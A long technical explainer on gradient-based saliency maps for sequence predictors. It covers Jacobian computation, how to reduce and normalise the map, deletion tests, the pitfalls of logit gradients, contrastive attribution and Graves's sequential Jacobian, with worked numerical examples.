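# Saliency maps for sequence models: what input-output gradients reveal about a predictor's use of the past

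## What a saliency map of a sequence predictor shows

A saliency map shows how strongly a model's output responds to each part of its input. For a sequence predictor, which processes a series in order and predicts the next element at each step, the map is a square table. Each row is a prediction, each column is an input, and each cell measures how much a small change in that input would change that prediction. Researchers use these tables to find out how much of the past a model's predictions depend on.

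The method came from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, and displayed the sizes of those derivatives as a picture. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the same derivative to language. One of its models reproduced a sentence word by word, and each word it produced got its own set of scores over the words before it. When the next word was "hate", the scores peaked around "hate" in the source sentence. Further into the output, the scores fell for the source words and rose for the words already produced. Together, these sets of scores form a table over time, with one row for each word produced.

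### Tokens, derivatives and the triangle

An autoregressive predictor, such as a language model, estimates each element of a sequence from the elements before it. These elements are called tokens, and a token can be a word, a piece of a word or a measurement in a time series. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Words are discrete, and a derivative requires a continuous input, so it is taken with respect to the embedding, the vector (list of numbers) that the model uses to represent the token.

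A derivative is a slope. The function x² has slope 6 at x = 3, so raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06. With several inputs there is one slope for each, found by moving that input while the others stay put. With vectors on both sides there is one slope for every pair of an output number and an input number, and the table of all of them is the Jacobian matrix. For a sequence predictor it falls into blocks:

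$$J(t,s) = \frac{\partial y(t)}{\partial x(s)}$$

Here x(s) is the embedding of input s, and y(t) is the model's output after reading input t. The output may be a vector of scores for the possible next tokens or the internal vector from which the model computes those scores. If x(s) and y(t) each have 2,048 entries, the block of derivatives of y(t) with respect to x(s) has about four million entries. A saliency map reduces each block to one number, such as the overall magnitude of its entries. The choice of number matters enough to need its own discussion.

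An autoregressive model's prediction can depend only on inputs the model has already read. Changing input 7 cannot alter the output at step 4, so every entry above the diagonal is exactly zero and the map is lower-triangular. Saliency maps of other models need not have this shape. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) studies speech networks that receive a whole recording at once, and inputs on both sides of the diagonal influence their outputs.

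### Which row is which

Throughout, row t is the prediction the model makes after reading input t, and column s is input s. The diagonal entry (t,t) is the effect of the latest input on that prediction. The lag is t minus s. In "The cat sat", the prediction of "sat" is in row 2 because the model has read two words, and the effect of "cat" on it is on the diagonal.

Many papers number rows by the predicted token instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes the prediction at position i as the probability of token i given the tokens before i. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) likewise assigns the loss at position t to token t, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) predicts the value at time t from the values at t−1 and earlier. Under that numbering, "sat" is row 3 and the entry for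 "cat" is one step below the diagonal. The diagonal is empty because the model's input doesn't include the token being predicted. Lag 1 in Wang and colleagues' numbering is therefore lag 0 here. It helps to check the numbering before comparing published maps, because the same model can have a bright diagonal in one figure and a blank one in another.

### How the past reaches the prediction

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at every step from the previous state and the new input. *RTL-Sequencer* (2026), a paper on timing in chip designs, gives the usual description, in which the state encodes the history so far and the output is a projection of the state. Input s can affect prediction t only by passing through every state in between, so J(t,s) contains a product of t minus s state-to-state Jacobians, and such products often shrink exponentially with the lag.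 Because the state has a fixed size, it has to discard some of the history. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (Ren, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites this lossy memory as the reason recurrent models are worse than attention at retrieving distant material exactly. The paper uses gradients to show which inputs interact in its recurrent modules, since these modules have no attention weights to plot.

A transformer gives each position direct access to the earlier ones. At position t, its attention heads form a weighted average of transformed vectors from positions up to t, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A residual connection then adds the result to the vector already at position t. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) splits the derivative of one such layer into three terms. The residual connection contributes an identity matrix, but only on the diagonal. The value pathway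 contributes the attention weight times a fixed matrix. The score pathway contributes a third term because changing input s also changes the weights. A plot of attention weights omits the residual and score terms. Normalisation also subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the same change has less effect on a vector with a large spread.

A state space model is a recurrent model whose state update is linear, h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t). If the matrices are fixed, we can calculate an input's influence on the state without running the model. *WaveSSM* (2026) gives the derivative of the final state h(T) with respect to input x(t) as A^(T−1−t) B. Newer selective versions let the matrices depend on the input, including the vector C(t) that turns the state into an output. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) shows that the derivative of the output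 then has two terms, one for the change in the state and one for the change in C(t). If C(t) depends only on the current input, the second term affects only the diagonal of the saliency map, where the output and input are from the same step.

### A map that is exactly right

Take a series of plain numbers and the predictor

$$y(t) = 1.2\,x(t) - 0.5\,x(t-1),$$

with x(0) counted as zero. Each input is a single number, so each Jacobian block is one number too and nothing needs squeezing. Over four inputs the map is:

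| | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) | x(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y(1)** | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **y(2)** | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **y(3)** | 0 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| **y(4)** | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The diagonal share is the diagonal entry divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its row. From the second row on, it is 1.2/1.7, or about 71 percent.

This map describes the predictor completely, because the slopes are the same at every input. The nudge can therefore be any size, so raising x(4) by 100 raises y(4) by exactly 120. The table is enough to compute every prediction without access to the model. If x(3) = 2 and x(4) = 3, then y(4) = 3.6 − 1.0 = 2.6. Simonyan and colleagues motivated their method with the same linear case, using a score in which the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. For a deep network, they replaced the score with its best linear approximation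 around one particular image. The disputes about saliency maps stem from that replacement, since the approximation may hold only very close to that image.

Even in the linear case, an input's contribution to the forecast is its slope multiplied by its value, not the slope alone. Here x(3) has a slope of −0.5 and a value of 2, so it contributes −1.0 to the forecast of 2.6. If x(3) had been zero, it would have contributed nothing, though its slope would have been the same. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes relevance as this product of slope and input value. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) uses "sensitivity" for the gradient's size and "salience" for gradient times input.

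An ordinary saliency map describes the predictor's response to a given sequence, so each derivative changes one input while holding the others fixed. The entry for y(3) and x(1) is zero because x(2) and x(3) stay the same when x(1) changes. If each forecast instead becomes the next input, x(1) does affect y(3) through the values in between, and changing x(1) by 0.1 moves y(3) by 0.0528. The map therefore doesn't show how a disturbance would spread through a sequence that the predictor generates.

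### Three things "use" can mean

People who ask whether a model uses an input may mean any of three quantities. Two of these coincide in the linear example, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

A gradient measures local sensitivity, which is the output's response to an infinitesimal change in the input. This can differ from the finite effect, which is the change in the output when somebody replaces or removes the input. For x², the slope at x = 0 is zero, yet replacing 0 with 3 changes the output by 9. At x = 3 the slope is 6, so a linear extrapolation to x = 0 gives a fall of 18, but the output falls by only 9. Madsen and colleagues criticize gradient methods because a person who asks which inputs mattered usually wants to know the effect of removing or substantially changing them, and a gradient approximates that effect only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change.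 Ordinary training does not specifically encourage such linearity.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to recover a quantity from a model's internal state. If it succeeds, the state contains that information, but the model may still ignore it. Suppose the two-lag predictor stored its last three inputs and gave the oldest, x(t−2), weight zero. A probe would recover x(t−2) perfectly, but changing x(t−2) would not affect the current forecast, and the gradient of the forecast with respect to x(t−2) would be zero.

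Meng and colleagues similarly distinguish the context a model has access to from the context that affects its output. They measure the effect of context both by removing everything outside a window and recording how much the output changes, which is a finite effect, and by computing Jacobians, which give local sensitivity. The Jacobian gives a separate figure for every distance without any choice of window, but truncation measures the loss in performance directly, as an error rate.

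### The deletion test

A saliency map is a kind of attribution, which is any assignment of scores to inputs meant to give each input's share in an output. An attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the model depends on. The usual check is a deletion test, which removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction falls.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the test its standard summary score, the area over the perturbation curve or AOPC. They ranked the regions of an image by an attribution, overwrote them with random pixels one after another from the top of the ranking, and recorded the classifier's score f after each step. With x⁽⁰⁾ the intact input and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the input after k removals,

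$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right],$$

averaged over all images in the data set. A ranking that puts the important regions first makes the score drop early, and the area is large.

The linear predictor provides an example, again with x(3) = 2 and x(4) = 3. Removing an input means setting it to zero, and the score is the forecast, which starts at 2.6. Ranking by the size of the slopes removes x(4) first, which lowers the forecast to −1.0, a drop of 3.6. Removing x(3) next brings the forecast to zero, a total drop of 2.6, and removing x(2) and x(1) changes nothing. The AOPC is (0 + 3.6 + 2.6 + 2.6 + 2.6)/5 = 2.28. If x(3) is removed before x(4), the AOPC is only 1.36, because removing x(3) raises the forecast. Yet both orders put the two inputs that matter ahead of the two that don't. The test therefore measures how well a ranking finds the inputs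 that support an output, which is narrower than finding all the inputs that affect it. A map of absolute slopes can't distinguish inputs that raise the output from inputs that lower it, because it omits the signs.

For language models, f is normally the probability or log-probability of a particular next token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and reports the signed change in log-probability, so a more negative AOPC is better in its tables. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) deletes tokens from both ends of the ranking. Deleting from the top gives comprehensiveness, where a large drop is good, and deleting from the bottom gives sufficiency, where a small drop is good.

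The test's authority is disputed. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, treats token removal as the ground truth for checking other methods, but notes that a text with missing tokens is an unnatural input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so calling one explanation "more faithful" is ambiguous unless the test is specified.

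Researchers disagree about how reliable gradient maps are. Liu and colleagues read the gradient directly, arguing that tokens with large derivatives also score highly in deletion tests. Others correct it first, using integrated gradients or similar methods, because the gradient at a single point can be noisy, or close to zero for an input that matters; Ferrando and colleagues summarise these reasons. Madsen and colleagues change the input and measure the effect, and also require the model's training to have included inputs with parts missing.

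## How the map is computed

Researchers start from the same calculation whether they read gradients directly or correct them first. They still have to choose which number in the output to differentiate, how to turn each gradient vector into one score, and how to scale and average the scores. Different choices can give quite different maps for the same model and text.

### The procedure

The first step is to run the model once on a fixed sequence, with its weights frozen and random training features such as dropout switched off. The sequence can be an existing text or one that the model generated earlier. In both cases the model receives the actual tokens at every position, regardless of what it would have predicted, which is called teacher forcing. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) uses teacher forcing in a visual tool for finding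 which parts of a prompt affect a response.

Next, we pick an output position t and a single number q computed from the output there, such as the log-probability of the token that comes next in the text. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, then gives the derivative of q with respect to each input embedding. Each derivative is a vector of the same length as the embedding. We reduce each vector to one number, write the numbers into row t, and repeat for the next position.

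```
x = embed(tokens)                # T vectors, each with D entries
y = model(x)                     # one forward pass
for t in 1..T:
    q = score(y[t])              # one number
    g = gradient of q w.r.t. x   # one backward pass, T vectors
    for s in 1..t:
        M[t,s] = reduce(g[s], x[s])
```

The gradient must be taken with respect to the embedding at each position, not the model's embedding table. The table has only one entry for "the", so if the word occurs five times, the gradient of that entry sums the gradients from all five occurrences. The text has no next token for the last row, so the model's own top prediction can be used instead.

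### Why one backward pass gives a whole row

Let J be the full Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with all the outputs stacked into one long vector and all the inputs into another. Software rarely builds J, and instead computes two kinds of products of J with a vector. The vector-Jacobian product vᵀJ gives the slope of a sum of the outputs, weighted by v, with respect to every input. The Jacobian-vector product Ju gives the rate at which every output changes as the inputs move in the direction u.

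The linear predictor y(t) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.5 x(t−1) shows the difference. If v = (0, 0, 1, 0), then vᵀJ is (0, −0.5, 1.2, 0), which is row 3 of the predictor's map. If u is the same vector, Ju is (0, 0, 1.2, −0.5), which is column 3 and gives the effect of x(3) on each forecast.

By the chain rule, a deep network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians. Backpropagation starts at the output with the vector v, multiplies it by the last layer's Jacobian to get another vector, and repeats this for each earlier layer down to the embeddings, so it never has to store a large matrix of derivatives. The result contains vᵀJ(t,s) for every s, so one pass gives a whole row. Forward-mode differentiation multiplies from the input end and gives columns.

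People sometimes try to save time by backpropagating the whole training loss, which sums the losses at all positions. This gives column sums instead of a row. In the linear example, v = (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 1.2). Each 0.7 is 1.2 minus 0.5, but the result doesn't show that two effects of opposite sign partly cancelled.

According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, computing a Jacobian-vector or vector-Jacobian product takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the function itself. Backpropagation also needs memory that grows with the depth of the computation, because it stores the intermediate values. In one of JAX's small examples, batching 128 vector-Jacobian products instead of looping over them cut the time from 70.5 to 3.5 milliseconds.

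The full Jacobian takes far more computation than a map of one scalar per position. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the computation for a function with n inputs and m outputs at about n·c runs of the function in forward mode and m·c in reverse mode, where c is usually 2 to 3. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model whose output vectors have 2,048 entries, the scalar map takes 1,000 backward passes and the full Jacobian about two million. Liu and colleagues timed one backward pass at 0.027 seconds on a workstation graphics card. At that speed, the scalar map would take 27 seconds and the full Jacobian about 15 hours.

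### Three ways to reduce a block to one number

The Frobenius norm uses the whole block. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries:

$$\|J(t,s)\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J(t,s)_{ij}^2}$$

The other two reductions start from the gradient of the chosen scalar, g(s) = ∂q/∂x(s). The gradient norm, ‖g(s)‖, is the length of this vector and equals the largest rate at which q can change per unit distance the embedding moves. Input times gradient is the dot product x(s)·g(s), the vector version of slope times value, and it can be negative.

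Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and only two possible next tokens, so its output is two logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The scalar is the first logit, and two earlier tokens, A and B, have these derivatives:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient of first logit | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Gradient of second logit | (0, 12) | (0, 0) |
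| **Frobenius norm of the block** | 13 | 10 |
| **Gradient norm, first logit** | 5 | 10 |
| **Input times gradient, first logit** | 7 | −2 |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The Frobenius norm ranks A above B because A has a large effect on the second logit. The gradient norm ranks B above A because it covers only the first logit. Input times gradient ranks A first again and gives B a slightly negative score. The first logit is very sensitive to B's embedding, but mostly in directions other than the embedding's own.

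"Input times gradient" can also mean two calculations. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, take the dot product of the input and the gradient. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a paper on a toolkit for sequence models, multiply the entries pair by pair in one case study and then take the length of the resulting vector. For A, the products are (3, 4), with sum 7 and length 5. For B, they are (6, −8), with sum −2 and length 10. The dot product ranks A above B, but the length ranks B above A and loses the sign. Gradient norms vary too, since Yin and Neubig add up the absolute entries while Tenney and colleagues use the Euclidean length.

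These choices affect results in real models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) computes each input token's average influence on later predictions in 16 language models and compares each model with the consensus of the others. The rank correlation was 0.77 when influence was measured by gradient length and 0.66 when it was measured by input times gradient. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a score is accurate, but the gap is large enough that results from the two reductions aren't interchangeable. Normalisation layers can also push input times gradient towards zero for a token that matters.

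### Estimating the Frobenius norm with random vectors

The Frobenius norm doesn't depend on picking one output number, but computing it exactly takes a backward pass for every entry of the output vector. Meng and colleagues do this for their speech models. Hutchinson's estimator is a cheaper alternative that uses random weights. Draw a vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of vvᵀ is then the identity matrix, so

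$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[v^\top J J^\top v] = \mathrm{tr}(JJ^\top) = \|J\|_F^2.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and for JJᵀ that equals the sum of all the squared entries of J.

Suppose each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For token A, v = (1, 1) gives vᵀJ = (3, 16), with squared length 265, and v = (1, −1) gives (3, −8), with squared length 73. The other two sign patterns repeat these values, so the average is 169, the square of A's norm of 13. For token B, every pattern gives a squared length of 100. A single draw therefore estimates A's norm as either 16.3 or 8.5, and half the time it ranks A below B, whose norm is 10.

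The same draw of v can be used for the whole row, since the backward pass returns vᵀJ(t,s) for every s. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use random vectors of length 1 and multiply by the number of outputs, which gives the same average. They show that the error is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. They were training image classifiers to be robust to small input changes, and with batches of 100 images, a single draw per image worked almost as well as the exact norm because errors in different images cancelled.

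The same cancellation helps when averaging over many cells of a saliency map, but not when reading a single cell. If the entries of v are normally distributed and a block has only one strong direction, eight draws leave a standard error of 50 percent in the squared norm. Maiorca and colleagues used eight draws at 128 output positions per document, or 1,024 backward passes, to measure totals over many cells. Eight draws are reasonable for such totals, but would be weak evidence that one token matters more than its neighbour.

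Random vectors also work on the input side. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives an algorithm that averages ‖Ju‖² over random input directions u. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) avoids derivatives by adding small random noise to the input, measuring the squared change in the output, and dividing by the variance of the noise. Adding the noise to only one embedding lets each run estimate a whole column of the map.

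### Logit, probability or log-probability

The scalar q is usually the logit of one token, its probability, or the logarithm of its probability. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_i = p_i \nabla \log p_i.$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the token's own logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients over all tokens. An input that raises every logit equally has no effect on the log-probability.

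In the two-token example, suppose the first token has probability 0.9. The formula then simplifies to 0.1 × (∇z₁ − ∇z₂). For token A this is 0.1 × (3, −8), and input times gradient is −0.5, compared with +7 for the first logit alone. Token A raises the first logit by 7 but the second by 12, so on balance it makes the first token less likely. A map of the first logit alone would wrongly show A as supporting the first token.

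Log-probabilities also have a disadvantage. The factor 0.1 is the probability of the other token, so it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.999 the factor is 0.001, and the softmax makes the whole row faint even though the logits respond to the inputs as strongly as before. The probability itself has the same problem, because its factor is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1.

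### Why a logit gradient can be arbitrary

The trouble with logits goes beyond this example. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a model's logit gradients can change completely while its predictions stay the same. Add any function g(x) of the input to all the logits:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_i}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i.$$

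Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because the common factor e^{g(x)} cancels. But the gradient of logit i becomes ∇z_i + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. If g(x) = −z₁(x), the first logit is zero for all inputs and its saliency map is blank. If g depends only on the third token, it can make column 3 bright in every logit's map.

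Language models can easily produce such a shift. The last step of a typical model multiplies the internal vector y(t) by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Adding the same vector c to every row adds c·y(t) to every logit, and this shift depends on the input because y(t) does. Training does little to determine c, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, which the shift doesn't change.

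Adding g to every logit doesn't affect scores that depend only on the probabilities, such as the probability itself, the log-probability, the training loss, and the difference between two logits, where g cancels. Subtracting the average logit from every logit also removes g, so a Frobenius norm computed after that step is unaffected, but the norm of the raw logits' Jacobian block can change. A block for the internal vector y(t) is unaffected by this shift, but stretching y(t) along one direction and shrinking the output matrix to compensate would change the block without changing any prediction.

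*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a deliberately altered version of VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps from the altered model's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of its class, while heatmaps from its probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with equal outputs and very different logit gradients.

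In practice, logit gradients from normally trained image classifiers often look sensible. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that they located the relevant image regions better than probability gradients did. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that the logits of such a classifier also form a rough model of how likely each image is. The gradient maps became clearer when they trained networks to improve this implicit model and deteriorated when they made it worse. The algebra therefore shows only that a logit map can mislead. Still, the safer options take no more computation for a language model, so a single raw logit is hard to justify as the default.

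### Comparing two candidate tokens

A contrastive score is the logit of a target token minus the logit of an alternative, which Yin and Neubig call the foil. Its gradient, ∇(z_target − z_foil), shows which inputs favour the target over the foil. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change this gradient, and it lacks the factor that makes rows of the map fade when the model is confident.

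Yin and Neubig's example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Input times gradient for "barking" alone gives the highest score to "from", the last token. The word "from" makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely, but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. Comparing "barking" with "crying" as the foil highlights "dog", while using "walking" as the foil highlights "stop".

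They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where a grammatical rule identifies the earlier word that decides between the two. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 such sentence types, contrastive scores from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The test assumes that the models follow the grammatical rule, so it measures agreement with linguists rather than faithfulness. The results are still a reason to be careful with ordinary maps that show little beyond the latest token, because much of each row may concern the general type of the next word, which the latest token largely determines.

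The drawback is that each foil gives a different map, so there is no single answer to which inputs led to "barking". A researcher who can choose the foil after seeing the maps has some freedom to choose the result.

### Normalising rows

Raw rows differ in scale, partly for reasons such as the model's confidence. Many researchers therefore divide each row by the sum of its absolute entries, which turns each entry into a share of the total. This makes the rows' shapes comparable but removes their size, so a prediction that barely responds to any input looks the same as one that responds strongly in the same proportions. The diagonal share can also fall because other entries grew, even if the latest token's effect has not changed.

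Shares also depend on the reduction. If a row has 3 on the diagonal and ten other entries of 1, the diagonal share is 3/13, or 23 percent. Squaring the entries first raises it to 9/19, or 47 percent. This happens easily because Hutchinson's estimator returns squared norms.

They also depend on which inputs are in the row. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In answers to 120 questions, the model's own earlier output tokens received 29 percent of the total attribution and the question received 25 percent. These shares fairly describe what helped to predict each next token, but Nguyen warns against concluding that the question mattered less to the answer, because the question also shaped those earlier output tokens. To compare parts of the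 prompt, Nguyen keeps the generated tokens in the input but scores only the prompt. In a translation ending in "noir", the highest score then moves from the preceding French words to "black".

### Averaging by lag

To summarise many sequences, researchers average the entries at the same distance from the diagonal, which gives a curve of influence against lag. Meng and colleagues add up the influence at each distance over a data set and then scale the curve to sum to 1. They measure how much context a model uses as one minus the curve's value at distance zero. This measure depends on how wide a window they include.

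Normalising the rows before adding them gives a different result from normalising afterwards. Suppose one row has 90 on the diagonal (lag 0) and 10 at lag 1, and another has 1 and 9. Adding first gives lag 0 a share of 91/110, or 83 percent, because the row with larger gradients dominates. Normalising each row first gives 50 percent, because every row then counts equally, however small its gradients.

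Long lags also occur less often. A sequence of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 entries at lag 0 but only 100 at lag 900, so the sum of the scores at each lag falls with distance even if the influence doesn't. Dividing each sum by the number of entries at that lag corrects this. Signed scores must be converted to absolute values before averaging, or positive and negative effects cancel.

Even a careful average doesn't show how the influence is distributed over rows. An average share of 1 percent at lag 100 could mean that every prediction depends slightly on the token 100 places back, or that one prediction in a hundred depends on that token entirely, perhaps because a name appeared there. These cases can be distinguished only by looking at the individual rows.

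The curve can also make the distant past look unimportant when it isn't. In Maiorca and colleagues' measurements, influence fell roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent between one half and two thirds. Each distant lag had a very small share, but there were so many that between a fifth and a third of the total influence came from more than 512 tokens back. A running total over lags shows this much better than the curve does.

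### Checking the derivatives

A program can return a plausible map with a mistake in it, such as rows that are off by one position. The standard check is to nudge an input by hand. Pick a prediction t, an input s and a random direction u of length 1, move the embedding x(s) by a small ε both ways, and compare:

$$\frac{q(x(s) + \varepsilon u) - q(x(s) - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon} \approx g(s) \cdot u.$$

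Nudging the input in both directions is more accurate than nudging it in one. For x³ at x = 2, the true slope is 12. With ε = 0.1, the two-sided formula gives 12.01, while a one-sided step gives 12.61. In an example from JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook*, nudging gives 1.3041 and automatic differentiation gives 1.3007, which is close enough to rule out a serious error. For whole blocks, PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes a fast version of this check that computes the single number vᵀJu, with random v and u, by nudging and by automatic differentiation.

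If ε is too large, the function's curvature makes the comparison inaccurate, and if it is too small, rounding errors do. The usual default of 10⁻⁶ assumes double-precision numbers, which have about 16 digits. In single precision the check often fails on correct code, and the advice in the forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?* is to raise ε to between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Many language models run at still lower precision, so it is best to convert them to higher precision before testing.

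Nudging an input that comes after t is also a useful check. The prediction shouldn't change at all, and if it does, the rows or columns are misaligned. Passing these tests shows that the derivatives are correct, but not that they predict the effect of a finite change in the input.

### Available tools

Few people need to write this code themselves. Sequence Salience shades the text by gradient norm or input times gradient, and works with models such as Gemma and Llama 2. Inseq produces the full table of inputs against outputs, and its step functions include contrastive scores for both logits and probabilities. *Interpreto* (2025) describes a newer library with ten attribution methods.

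The tools' defaults differ, so it helps to check them before comparing maps. By default, Interpreto's *Saliency* differentiates the logit and multiplies the gradient by the input. It then averages the scores of the tokens in each word, whereas Sequence Salience adds them. This difference can reverse the ranking of longer stretches of text. A sentence of 20 tokens with scores of 0.01 each ranks above a two-token phrase with scores of 0.05 each if the tool adds (0.2 to 0.1), but below it if the tool averages (0.01 to 0.05).

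## The case for reading the gradient directly

The simplest way to read a saliency map is to treat the size of each entry as a measure of how strongly the prediction depends on that input. People who read maps this way accept that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input, but they argue that it is exact within that limit and needs fewer assumptions than the alternatives.

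The gradient is exact to first order, which means that as the change in the input shrinks, the error in the predicted change in output shrinks faster. For x² at x = 3, a step of 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, and halving the step cuts the error to a quarter. Calculating the gradient doesn't require anyone to choose a blank input or replacement token.

The Jacobian also combines the effects of every path through the network. For example, in a two-layer model with residual connections, the first layer might add 0.4 times position 1 to position 2, and the second might add 0.5 times position 2 and 0.1 times position 1 to position 3. The direct path from input 1 to output 3 has slope 0.1, and the path through position 2 has slope 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so J(3,1) is 0.3. Someone who looked only at the direct path would miss two thirds of the effect. Maiorca and colleagues write a transformer's whole Jacobian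 as this kind of sum, starting with single-step paths and then adding those with two or more steps.

The same calculation works for any differentiable model, whereas some correction methods need special rules for each type of layer. It also takes little compute: one backward pass per row. In the example that Liu and colleagues timed, the backward pass took less than half as long as the forward pass because they needed derivatives only for the inputs, not for the model's weights.

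### Graves's sequential Jacobian

This approach is older than the transformer. Graves, in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to know where a recurrent network gets its context from, and defined the sequential Jacobian as

$$J^{tt'}_{ki} = \frac{\partial y_k^t}{\partial x_i^{t'}}.$$

This is the derivative of output unit k at time t with respect to input i at time t′. These derivatives are the individual entries of the blocks J(t,s). Graves usually plotted the derivatives of a single output at a single time with respect to the inputs at all times.

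To compute a slice, Graves set one output unit's error signal to that unit's activation and all the others to zero, then ran the usual backward pass. Using the activation multiplies the whole slice by a constant, which doesn't matter because Graves compared only relative sizes within a slice. However, the error signal enters before the unit's activation function, so for a network with softmax outputs the slice shows the gradient of one logit, which can change without any change in the predictions.

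The book's first example is a bidirectional network that reads handwriting from the movements of a pen. It processes the sequence both forwards and backwards, so its map has entries on both sides of the diagonal. For an output at step 300, the derivatives stayed large for about 100 steps before and after.

Later examples are easier to check against common sense. In one, the network labelled a handwritten "i" in a word ending in "ing". Its output was most sensitive to the end of the word, possibly because "ing" is a common ending. Sensitivity also spiked at the end of the sequence, where the writer had gone back to dot the "i". The sensitive region was narrower and more symmetrical in another network, which used preprocessed inputs that leave out such delayed strokes and describe each stretch of the line more fully. In a network that spotted German keywords in speech, the output for "Donnerstag"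 was most sensitive to the first part of the word. The ending "tag" also occurs in "Montag" and "Freitag", so it does little to identify the word.

These are single plots, so they illustrate the method more than they test it. The dot is still good evidence, because a spike so far from the letter is hard to explain any other way.

### Two warnings, and how far rescaling answers them

Graves stressed that sensitivity is not the same as importance. A network can be very sensitive to an input that never changes, such as a corner pixel in pictures that all have the same background, or the first moment of recordings that always begin in silence. Such an input provides no useful context, but training never penalises a large slope there. Inputs with low variance also tend to get larger derivatives, because the network has to respond to smaller changes in them. In the handwriting example, the pen's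 horizontal position had larger derivatives than its vertical position, and Graves warned against concluding that the network used it more.

Rescaling partly fixes this. Suppose two inputs matter equally, but one typically varies by 1 and the other by 0.01. The model's slope for the second input must then be 100 times larger, so a map of raw slopes makes that input look 100 times more important. Multiplying each slope by the input's standard deviation gives the two inputs equal scores. It also gives a score of zero to an input that never changes.

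But Graves standardised the inputs in every experiment to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training set, and the horizontal position still had larger derivatives. Graves's explanation is that horizontal position mostly rises steadily as the pen crosses the page, while vertical position fluctuates around a baseline. A single standard deviation for the whole data set includes that steady rise, so it overstates how much the horizontal position varies from letter to letter. The silent start of a recording causes a similar problem because the sound features vary a lot later on, so the standard deviation would have to be computed separately for the start.

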